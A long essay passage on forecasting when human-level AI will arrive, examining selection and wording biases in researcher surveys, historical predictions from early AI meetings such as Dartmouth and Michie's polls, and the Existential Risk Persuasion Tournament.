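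People at AGI conferences had given a similar date before. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference in a series that Ben Goertzel helped to start. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2040. The Turing test is a different milestone from HLMI, and some of the same people may have answered both surveys, so the match adds little independent support for the date. It suggests that opinion in that community had stayed near 2040.

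Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer to find out whether sceptics had stayed silent. They got three replies, all with dates earlier than their group's mean. These replies give little reassurance that sceptics weren't missing, because the mean in every group is at least 22 years later than the median, so most of the original respondents also gave dates earlier than their group's mean.

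Suppose three quarters of the respondents gave predictions earlier than the mean. If the non-respondents had the same views, there would be a 42% chance that three of them picked at random were all earlier than the mean. If the non-respondents were more sceptical, and only 60% of them were earlier than the mean, the chance would be 22%. The likelihood ratio is about 2, which is very weak evidence that non-respondents were no more sceptical than respondents, and it is weaker still because the other 25 people never answered and may have been the sceptics.

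### Inviting everyone who publishes

Katja Grace and her colleagues survey AI researchers by inviting everyone who has recently published at leading AI venues and whose contact details they can find, including those who have never thought about AGI. This avoids the extra selection effect of surveying people who attend an AGI conference, but the sample is still limited to people who chose to go into AI.

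For the 2016 survey, Grace's team contacted 1,634 authors from two large machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, or 21%, replied. The team then compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents on citation counts, seniority, gender and country of origin, and found little difference. This makes a large bias from those characteristics unlikely, but researchers with the same number of citations can still disagree completely about AGI, and those who find the subject silly may be less likely to reply.

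*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 17% of those contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when the survey expanded from two venues to six. Those rates are normal for large surveys of specialists, but a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

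A low response rate can, in theory, allow a large bias. Suppose timelines have a standard deviation of 10 years, as in the earlier examples, and the 15% who replied were the 15% with the shortest timelines. By the truncation formula, their average would be 15.5 years earlier than the profession's. The 2023 respondents disagreed with each other too widely for this to have happened, but a milder bias is possible.

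AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey describes how the team tried to prevent this. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team offered $50, which gives people a reason to answer unrelated to their opinions, and sent repeated reminders. In 2022 the response rate was about 8 or 9% before the reminders and about 17% after them. Grace also tried invitations with the logos of different organisations, some known for their concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. The test was rough because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

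In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions in 2023 left without answering any, and they could see only the first three pages.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had thought about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Only 7.6% had thought about it extensively. If their forecasts were 20 years earlier than everyone else's, removing all of them would make the average forecast only 1.5 years later. An excess of enthusiasts in the sample therefore can't explain the results. This calculation is less useful for ruling out a weaker bias spread across many people, such as a slight reluctance to reply among researchers who find forecasts of AGI tiresome.

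AI Impacts has another check for bias from enthusiasts, but it covers the danger of AI rather than timelines. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5%, both among all respondents and among those who had barely thought about AI's social impact. Enthusiasts could still skew the predicted dates, because a researcher can be thrilled by fast progress without worrying about extinction.

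Some people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 the team added a link that let non-respondents explain why they hadn't taken part. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 used it, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Their reasons resemble the one Hubert Dreyfus gave Müller and Bostrom. Twelve answers are too few to show how common such refusals are, and someone who says she has no time might have made time if she thought the subject mattered.

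AI Impacts identified only one clear bias in dates, and it makes the survey's forecast too late. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had taken theirs in North America. In 2016, the two groups' average forecasts were 30 and 74 years away. But in 2023, people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average author. If half of the invited authors had studied in Asia and the rest gave dates 44 years later, people who had studied in Asia would be 42% of respondents, and the survey's average date would be 3.5 years too late.

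The 44-year gap between regions is also a reason to be careful when interpreting the two-decade gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Researchers from both regions publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the regional gap. They may read the question differently, or people may absorb expectations about technology from those around them when they are students. If so, a 20-year gap between two communities could arise even if neither had special knowledge and nobody chose a career because it seemed promising.

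### What a change of wording does

The respondents' dates have moved a good deal between rounds:

| Round | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The 2016 figure for full automation is from the later paper by Grace and colleagues, and is two years earlier than Alexander's.) The forecast for HLMI moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years over the next 14 months. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 round, describes advanced AI in its title as coming "sooner than we thought".

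A change in who was asked can't explain the jump in 2023. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with the full sample from six venues and found very similar views. The questions were also nearly identical in both rounds. But between the rounds, ChatGPT had come out and prominent researchers had signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Respondents had new evidence and were hearing much more talk about AI, and the survey can't separate the two influences.

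Their forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks included in both rounds, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace's team had also asked about in 2016, 15 now had later dates than in 2016, although HLMI had an earlier one. Some of this contrast makes sense, because a general speed-up has more time to affect distant milestones. Still, respondents clearly weren't deriving their HLMI dates by adding up their task forecasts. Someone's AGI timeline can change a lot while her expectations for the next few years change little, so after a retreat it is worth checking whether both have moved.

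The wording of a question can shift forecast dates as much as a year of news does. Grace and colleagues randomly divided respondents into two halves. One half named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. People who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Because the split was random, the difference came from the wording.

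The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years in the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. They point out that the question about occupations came after several others on specific jobs, and that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science. They also tried a third method, asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come during their careers. Extrapolating from those answers gave 19 years, close to the 24 years from asking about HLMI directly and far below the 93 years for full automation.

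The two-decade gap that AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and their colleagues looks less impressive next to these figures. The wording of a question alone can shift researchers' answers by 17 years, so a forecaster who compares a guest's offhand "about ten years" with a published survey can't attribute the whole difference to who was invited. To find out how unusual the guests are, she should ask them the survey's question word for word.

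She should also check how the survey team combined the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Grace and colleagues average the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 50%, 50% and 5%. The median of the dates at which they each reach 50% is 2040, but their average probability for that year is only 35%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later. Müller and Bostrom reported the median of people's dates and used a less demanding definition of HLMI, so their 2040 is hard to compare with the 2061 that Grace reported for her 2016 survey.

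### Better informed or more optimistic

Wording matters less for comparisons between groups that answered the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff are about as strongly selected by career as a group could be. They chose to work at a company that is trying to build very capable AI, they talk to each other every day, and their employer benefits if the technology succeeds. They also see models and results before the public does.

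Other answers in the survey give some support to the idea that experience matters. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. People who have seen AI speed up their work this much have a reason to expect short timelines that outsiders lack. But these are self-reported estimates, and the METR trial described earlier found that programmers could be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

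Sacher and colleagues also asked people about their own jobs. More than half of the staff think that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a roofer and a programmer could agree about the future of AI and still give opposite answers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to draw similar conclusions from a given level of AI ability, and to disagree mainly about how soon AI will reach it.

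The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. If the career filter were the main reason for short timelines, the experts should have given an earlier date than the superforecasters, who come from outside the field. The superforecasters were not selected for optimism about AI, so their earlier date suggests that an attentive outsider could reach a short timeline on the evidence, at least for a milestone with a published trend to extrapolate.

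Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, though by less than superforecasters and the public had. This doesn't show that the experts were unbiased, because people can be selected for optimism and still expect too little progress. A survey can measure how far apart two groups' predictions are, but only outcomes can show which group was closer, and there are no outcomes yet for AGI itself.

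Surveys could at least show when the gap between groups appears. Most surveys question new people each time, but the Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same panel, which, as Sarma and colleagues note, makes it possible to track how individuals change their minds. Researchers could do the same with students, asking for their timelines before they choose a speciality and again a few years later. If the students who go on to work on AGI already had shorter timelines at the start, selection explains at least part of the gap. If their timelines shorten only after they join the field, researchers would still have to find out whether the cause was better evidence or being around people who already had short timelines.

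## Predictions made at influential AI meetings since 1956

For most of the famous AI meetings of the 1950s and 1960s, we know what one or two speakers predicted but almost nothing about what the other attendees believed before or afterwards. People often cite the failed forecasts from these meetings as proof that AI researchers who get together talk each other into dates that are far too early, but this gap in the record makes the evidence weaker than they suggest.

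### A summer at Dartmouth

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund ten men for two months of research at Dartmouth College on what McCarthy called "artificial intelligence". They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they wrote that they expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems if a carefully selected group worked together for a summer.

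The passage promises progress on one of several problems and gives no date for human-level AI, although people sometimes retell it as a plan to build a thinking machine by September. It was still too optimistic about what a group could do in two months. The selection of participants was also one-sided, because the work was to start from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and anyone who found that absurd had little reason to come.

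The foundation's director of biological and medical research was unsure whether it would pay for such a visionary project, according to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. The foundation eventually gave half of what McCarthy had asked for. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) lists ten official participants: Herbert Gelernter, McCarthy, Minsky, Trenchard More, Allen Newell, Rochester, Arthur Samuel, Oliver Selfridge, Herbert Simon and Ray Solomonoff.

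They hardly worked as a group. They came at different times, and McCarthy later recalled, in notes for MIT CSAIL's *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, that everyone had their own research agenda and was "not much deflected" from it. Solomonoff hoped to convince the others that machine learning was important, and by the time he left he knew a lot about Turing machines. The best-known result of the summer was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, which Newell and Simon had started work on before they came. Dartmouth College (2006), in the programme for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, credits it with showing that AI had a future, but because it was already under way, it is weak evidence of what the gathering achieved.

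The Dartmouth workshop was therefore a weak case of social immersion. It doesn't seem to have made McCarthy more cautious either. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) quotes Hans Moravec, who wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. McCarthy didn't say until 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. The optimism came before the workshop and outlasted it, and there is no record of anyone asking the participants for a predicted date, either when they arrived or when they left.

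### Four predictions at a banquet

The most quoted forecasts of the period come from a talk Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, presenting joint work with Newell. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contained four predictions for the next ten years. Simon confirmed the number in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email to a professor who had asked him for the source.

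| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. A stricter judge of "discover" and "important" could insist on a date in the 2020s |
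| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | There is no clear date, because critics disagree about what qualifies |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about what such programs are like | This has not happened, though computer models are now common in parts of psychology |

All four predictions missed the deadline. The chess prediction, which is the easiest to score, took 40 years instead of 10.

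Simon also said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Over 60 years later, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged that the world was still some distance from that. The gap has narrowed a great deal since 2020, and Simon gave no deadline, so the prediction is hard to score.

The talk is poor evidence about AI gatherings, though. Simon was speaking to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like supply routes and factory schedules, and he had formed his forecasts before he arrived. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also describe heavy criticism of the forecasts from psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming.

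An assumption shared by AI's pioneers better explains the error. According to a 1983 history quoted by Muehlhauser, they believed that chess contained the essence of human thought, so a program that played great chess would have captured the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. If they had been right, a champion chess program would have been a sign that general AI was close, but the one that arrived in 1997 could only play chess. Surveying more of the pioneers in 1957 would not have exposed the mistake, because they all held the same assumption.

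### The predictions people quote

Luke Muehlhauser wrote his review for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether AI's history of hype was a reason to distrust current forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and looked up the original sources of many well-known predictions. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much there was.

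His best example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy, who estimated it would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't find that remark in any source earlier than 1977, so Minsky may have misremembered himself as more cautious than he was. Darrach also wrote that others in the field told him 15 years, but that claim is no more reliable than the Minsky quote.

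Muehlhauser's defence of another famous line is less convincing. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and services that involve meeting people. But people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave the typing to him. Simon was describing what machines would be able to do and, separately, which jobs it would make economic sense to give them. He does seem to have meant human-level AI, and his prediction was wrong.

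Even an accurate quotation may be only one of several forecasts the person made. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive advance in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. The wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to 24, so he was updating in the right direction.

Cautious forecasts from the same years get less attention. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported in 1960 that a study group convened for the US Air Force did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military value before 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for 15 years, but added that it might be 10 years or 500.

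Muehlhauser also notes that most early AI papers give no forecast at all, and suggests that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write one down. Consistent with this, he counted only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992 in the collection of published predictions described in the previous section. Researchers still thought about the future in those two decades, but they had learned from earlier embarrassments to keep quiet about dates. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the version he used, 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on 1990s mailing lists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

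Still, a researcher's silence is weak evidence of scepticism. The clearest sceptic Muehlhauser found among the early AI scientists was Shannon, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser found no other pessimistic forecasts from AI scientists in the time he had. We can't tell how many of the researchers who said nothing agreed with Shannon and how many agreed with Simon.

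Shannon's case weakens the argument that people were too optimistic because of the company they kept. He had co-written the Dartmouth proposal and knew the optimists well, yet Muehlhauser thinks his expectations look reasonable in hindsight. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer in which no single component had an easily described job, as is largely true of neural networks.

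### A poll that was not taken at a lecture

The earliest known poll on human-level AI dates from 1972, but accounts differ on who was polled. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) says that Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh University's machine intelligence department, polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Michie did lecture there in November 1972. But the article he based on those lectures, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), describes the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, and doesn't say that they attended the lectures.

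The poll asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the answers as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for between 20 and 50 years, and 42% for more than 50. (The total is 101% because of rounding.)

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that these answers were not especially optimistic. She takes the median to be 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys. The respondents had only about five options, so someone who expected it to take 35 years might have rounded up to 50. If we instead spread the middle group's answers evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median is about 42 years. That is close to the 45 years that AI researchers gave in Grace's 2016 survey.

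About 59% of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2022. They were too early, but by much less than people usually assume of predictions from the period. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says very little about his method, so the 67 respondents may not represent the field. However, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a paper at an AI conference the following year, took a similar view. It described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought, although Powell quotes it as reporting a "strong mood of optimism".

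### The fiftieth anniversary

In July 2006 Dartmouth held a three-day conference, AI@50, to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1956 workshop. The speakers included five of the original participants and many leading researchers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped pay for the conference and funded places for 25 young postdocs. If AI gatherings reliably made people too optimistic, a conference celebrating the field's anniversary should have been a good place to see it.

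The audience at AI@50 in 2006 voted electronically on when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never", so at most 18% expected it by 2056.

The poll has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows how many people voted, and the web page with the original results has disappeared. Muehlhauser suspects that many voters were students and that some took the question to be partly about consciousness. "Every aspect" is also a much harder standard than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The phrase echoes the conjecture in the 1955 proposal, so four in ten voters in effect rejected the field's founding idea.

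The five veterans also disagreed among themselves, although they had known each other for half a century. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Selfridge thought machines would by then plan better and have something like feelings, but would still fall short of people, while More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Solomonoff, who was 80, believed that really smart machines were not far off. The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006) reported that he was still in touch with some of the others.

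### Different meetings, different answers

Three years later, attendees of the AGI-09 conference gave a median date of 2040 for AI that could pass the Turing test, as the previous section described. Little happened in AI between AI@50 and AGI-09 that would explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since a machine could pass for human in conversation without simulating every aspect of intelligence. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in who attended.

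The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because they asked people at different conferences the same main questions in one summer. Two large mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, ran back to back in Stockholm in July, and a joint meeting on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI conference, took place in Prague in August. The researchers approached attendees at random, emailed them a survey, and received 119 complete responses from Stockholm and 45 from Prague.

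The median forecast among all respondents was 25 years until AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and 50 years until it could do 99%. The Prague group predicted earlier dates with more certainty. The difference held for all five milestones after Gruetzemacher and colleagues controlled for occupation, region and gender. The survey never used the term "AGI", so a shared slogan can't explain the difference.

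Five or six weeks is too short for news about AI to explain a consistent difference, so the difference must come mainly from who attended, what happened at the conferences, or who replied to the survey. The survey can't separate these causes. Prague attendees may have gone because they already had short timelines, or several days of talks may have shortened their timelines. Response rates don't help much, because the percentages Gruetzemacher and colleagues report for each conference don't match their own counts.

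People outside the field sometimes predict earlier dates than experts do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by Toby Walsh in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for high-level machine intelligence. A third group, people who had read an online article about a poker-playing AI, gave a median of 2039. These readers were presumably more interested in AI than most of the public, but they had not spent years with AI researchers. A forecaster who saw only the early dates given at a gathering might attribute them to the gathering's influence, even though the poker article attracted people whose dates were just as early.

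### Sceptics who expected too little

Wrong predictions that AI would succeed are easier to remember than wrong predictions that it would fail. If someone says a machine will do something within ten years, people can ridicule the prediction once the ten years have passed, but a prediction that no machine ever will has no deadline, and by the time a machine does it, few people remember who said it couldn't.

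The librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first books against AI in 1961. He argued that translating between human languages takes intuition, which computers can't have, but he had mistaken a limit of the methods he knew for a limit of computers. He seemed to be right in 1966, when an official committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government cancelled its funding for such projects. But at AI@50, Peter Norvig of Google described a statistical system that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research team spoke Arabic.

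The predictions of Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who refused to fill in a timelines survey, are harder to score. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND to be unimpressive, but after reading it he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Read literally, some of those claims have proved false, but Muehlhauser takes the phrase to mean a computer programmed with the methods of the time, and on that reading the report was a success.

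Many in the audience at AI@50 may also have been too sceptical. They disagreed when Ray Kurzweil argued in a talk there that AI would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years, by 2031. By 2025, participants in an experiment with five-minute text chats were picking the language model GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. That result meets a lenient version of the test six years before Kurzweil's deadline. His bet with Mitch Kapor requires much longer conversations, so the doubters could still be right about a strict version.

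It is too early to tell whether the 82% of the AI@50 audience who expected full simulation of human intelligence to take more than 50 years or never to happen were right. Forecasts from the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If AGI were the same thing as simulating "every aspect of human intelligence", there would be about an even chance that the 82% were too pessimistic.

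### What happened to people's views at meetings

None of these forecasts shows how a meeting affected the people who attended, and the historical record contains only a few anecdotes about that.

At a panel discussion in 1961, AI optimists failed to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs. Pierce described the limits of computers and admitted that he was no expert on them. McCarthy called his general picture "almost completely false", but Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points one by one. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could read print faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser uses the exchange to show that outsiders could resist the most prominent people in AI. But few people concede in front of an audience, and Pierce was a senior scientist whose position Shannon, who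 was on the panel, called sound. A young visitor alone among the optimists might have found it harder to resist.

Longer contact could also make people more cautious, because those who stayed had to make a demonstrated system work on a second problem. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, found it growing explosively, and wondered how far off general intelligence could be. When he joined a few years later as a graduate student, the problems looked harder, and the impressive demonstrations had turned out to be only demonstrations.

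Muehlhauser drew a similar distinction when he imagined himself in that era. He thought he might well have accepted the hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours of serious study, he thought he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. He admitted he couldn't be sure, since he already knew what had happened.

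Researchers have also used meetings to try to lower expectations. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, held near the peak of a commercial boom, where senior AI scientists worried that expectations had risen too high and would end in disaster. They were mainly concerned about programs that imitated specialists such as doctors, not human-level AI.

One organiser, Michie, did set out to measure forecasts before and after a meeting. In June 1972, some months before his London lectures, he brought ten men together for five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Powell, who studied the archives, found that Michie had prepared two copies of a questionnaire for each participant, one for the first day and one for the last. Participants were to estimate when machines would approach adult human intelligence, on a scale from 5 to 50 years.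 Michie later used the same questionnaire for his poll of the 67 computer scientists.

Michie therefore had most of the design of a good study. The first-day answers could have shown how far his guests differed from other people in the field, and the last-day answers whether five days together had changed their minds. He had selected mostly friends and colleagues. The only participant without a background in the subject was Lord Balfour, a director of the Bank of Scotland, who had a personal interest in it. The villa's director complained that the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

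Michie's article gives results only for the 67, and Powell reports none from the villa. If the forms turn up, they will be worth reading, because very little could have happened in AI during those five days to change a forecast. With only ten men, though, they would not settle much. Even if each man had been equally likely to move his date earlier or later, eight or more would have moved it earlier about 5% of the time.

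## Forecasting tournaments in which participants tried to persuade each other

Michie planned to compare his guests' forecasts before and after five days together. Half a century later, the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and their colleagues made this comparison on a larger scale, with people who disagreed, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. They hardly changed each other's minds, even though they had four months to argue, far longer than our forecaster's weekend.

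### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put experts and superforecasters in separate teams, and later merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Avital Morris, who wrote about the tournament with its organisers, reports that participants produced more than five million words of reasoning and debate.

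Nobody could pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had noted a few months earlier that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for distant dates. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts best got the highest scores.

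This method rewards people for understanding the other side without requiring them to agree with it. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% still scores well if she correctly predicts that the experts will say 3%.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, but that doesn't necessarily mean the lower estimates are more accurate. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may come from knowing each other well.

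### Who came and who stayed

Summaries of the tournament give different numbers of experts. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Hadshar's table of AI risk forecasts includes 88 superforecasters, which is impossible if only 80 took part. The tournament's main report gives the reverse, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate.

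To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter, then chose the best qualified of several hundred applicants. Comments beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the report's finding that about 42% of the experts recruited this way had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The experts therefore resembled the guests at our forecaster's retreat more than the researchers who answer Grace's surveys.

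The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. When half of a group leaves, its median can change even if nobody changes their mind, or stay the same even if some people do. The experts who joined may also have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. One commenter speculates that this is because entering a forecasting tournament was a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster.

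### Forecasts of dates and forecasts of danger

The tournament's two main timeline questions used unusual milestones. One asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The other asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a certain year that AGI existed. The table gives the groups' final medians, with two of the risk questions for comparison.

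| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 32–34 and 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 27–32 and 5 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 27–32 and 5 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 27–32 and 5 |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 88 and 30 |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 88 and 29 |

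The groups disagreed less about whether AGI would arrive this century than about whether it would cause extinction. The experts' odds on AGI by 2100 were a little over twice the superforecasters', while their odds on extinction were eight times as high. However, only five to nine AI experts answered the timeline questions, so the experts' medians on those questions could easily have been different with other experts.

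During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38% on the date of advanced AI and by 42% on the Bostrom question. The standard deviation of the AI experts' estimates rose by 35% and 207%, but in groups of nine and five, a single changed answer could have caused that. The superforecasters' estimates became more alike, as the Zurich students' estimates did once they could see each other's. The superforecasters may have converged because they shared good evidence, deferred to colleagues with strong records, or lost some members with unusual views.

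The teams' written reasons included other people's opinions as well as evidence about AI. Some teams cited Cotra's Bio Anchors model and Karnofsky's forecasts. Hadshar also lists the argument that people who have spent a lot of time thinking about timelines tend to have shorter ones. That argument should get less weight because people who find short timelines plausible may be more likely to spend time thinking about them.

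Discussion did change forecasts of spending on computing power for the largest AI experiment by 2030. The experts started well above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Participants who favoured low figures argued that training costs had been stable for years and that big companies were cutting their budgets. One commenter on the results thought that even the experts' first forecasts looked too low. If so, the discussion made the experts less accurate, and debate with sceptics can bias a forecast towards slow progress.

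Morris writes that the organisers had expected discussion to bring forecasts of extinction from AI closer together, but that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

People who don't change their minds in a debate may still give very different forecasts when the question changes slightly. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. A straight line between the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070. The definitions differ, which may explain much of the gap. But answers were inconsistent within the survey too. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by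 2070 at least an even chance, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Poor debate may be one reason for the stalemate. In comments on the announcement, one participant said his team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. A third recalled that experts and superforecasters didn't start talking to each other until everyone had been participating for months, and that nobody was required to post by then. But he thought other reasons for the stalemate were stronger. Weak engagement also can't explain why the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts.

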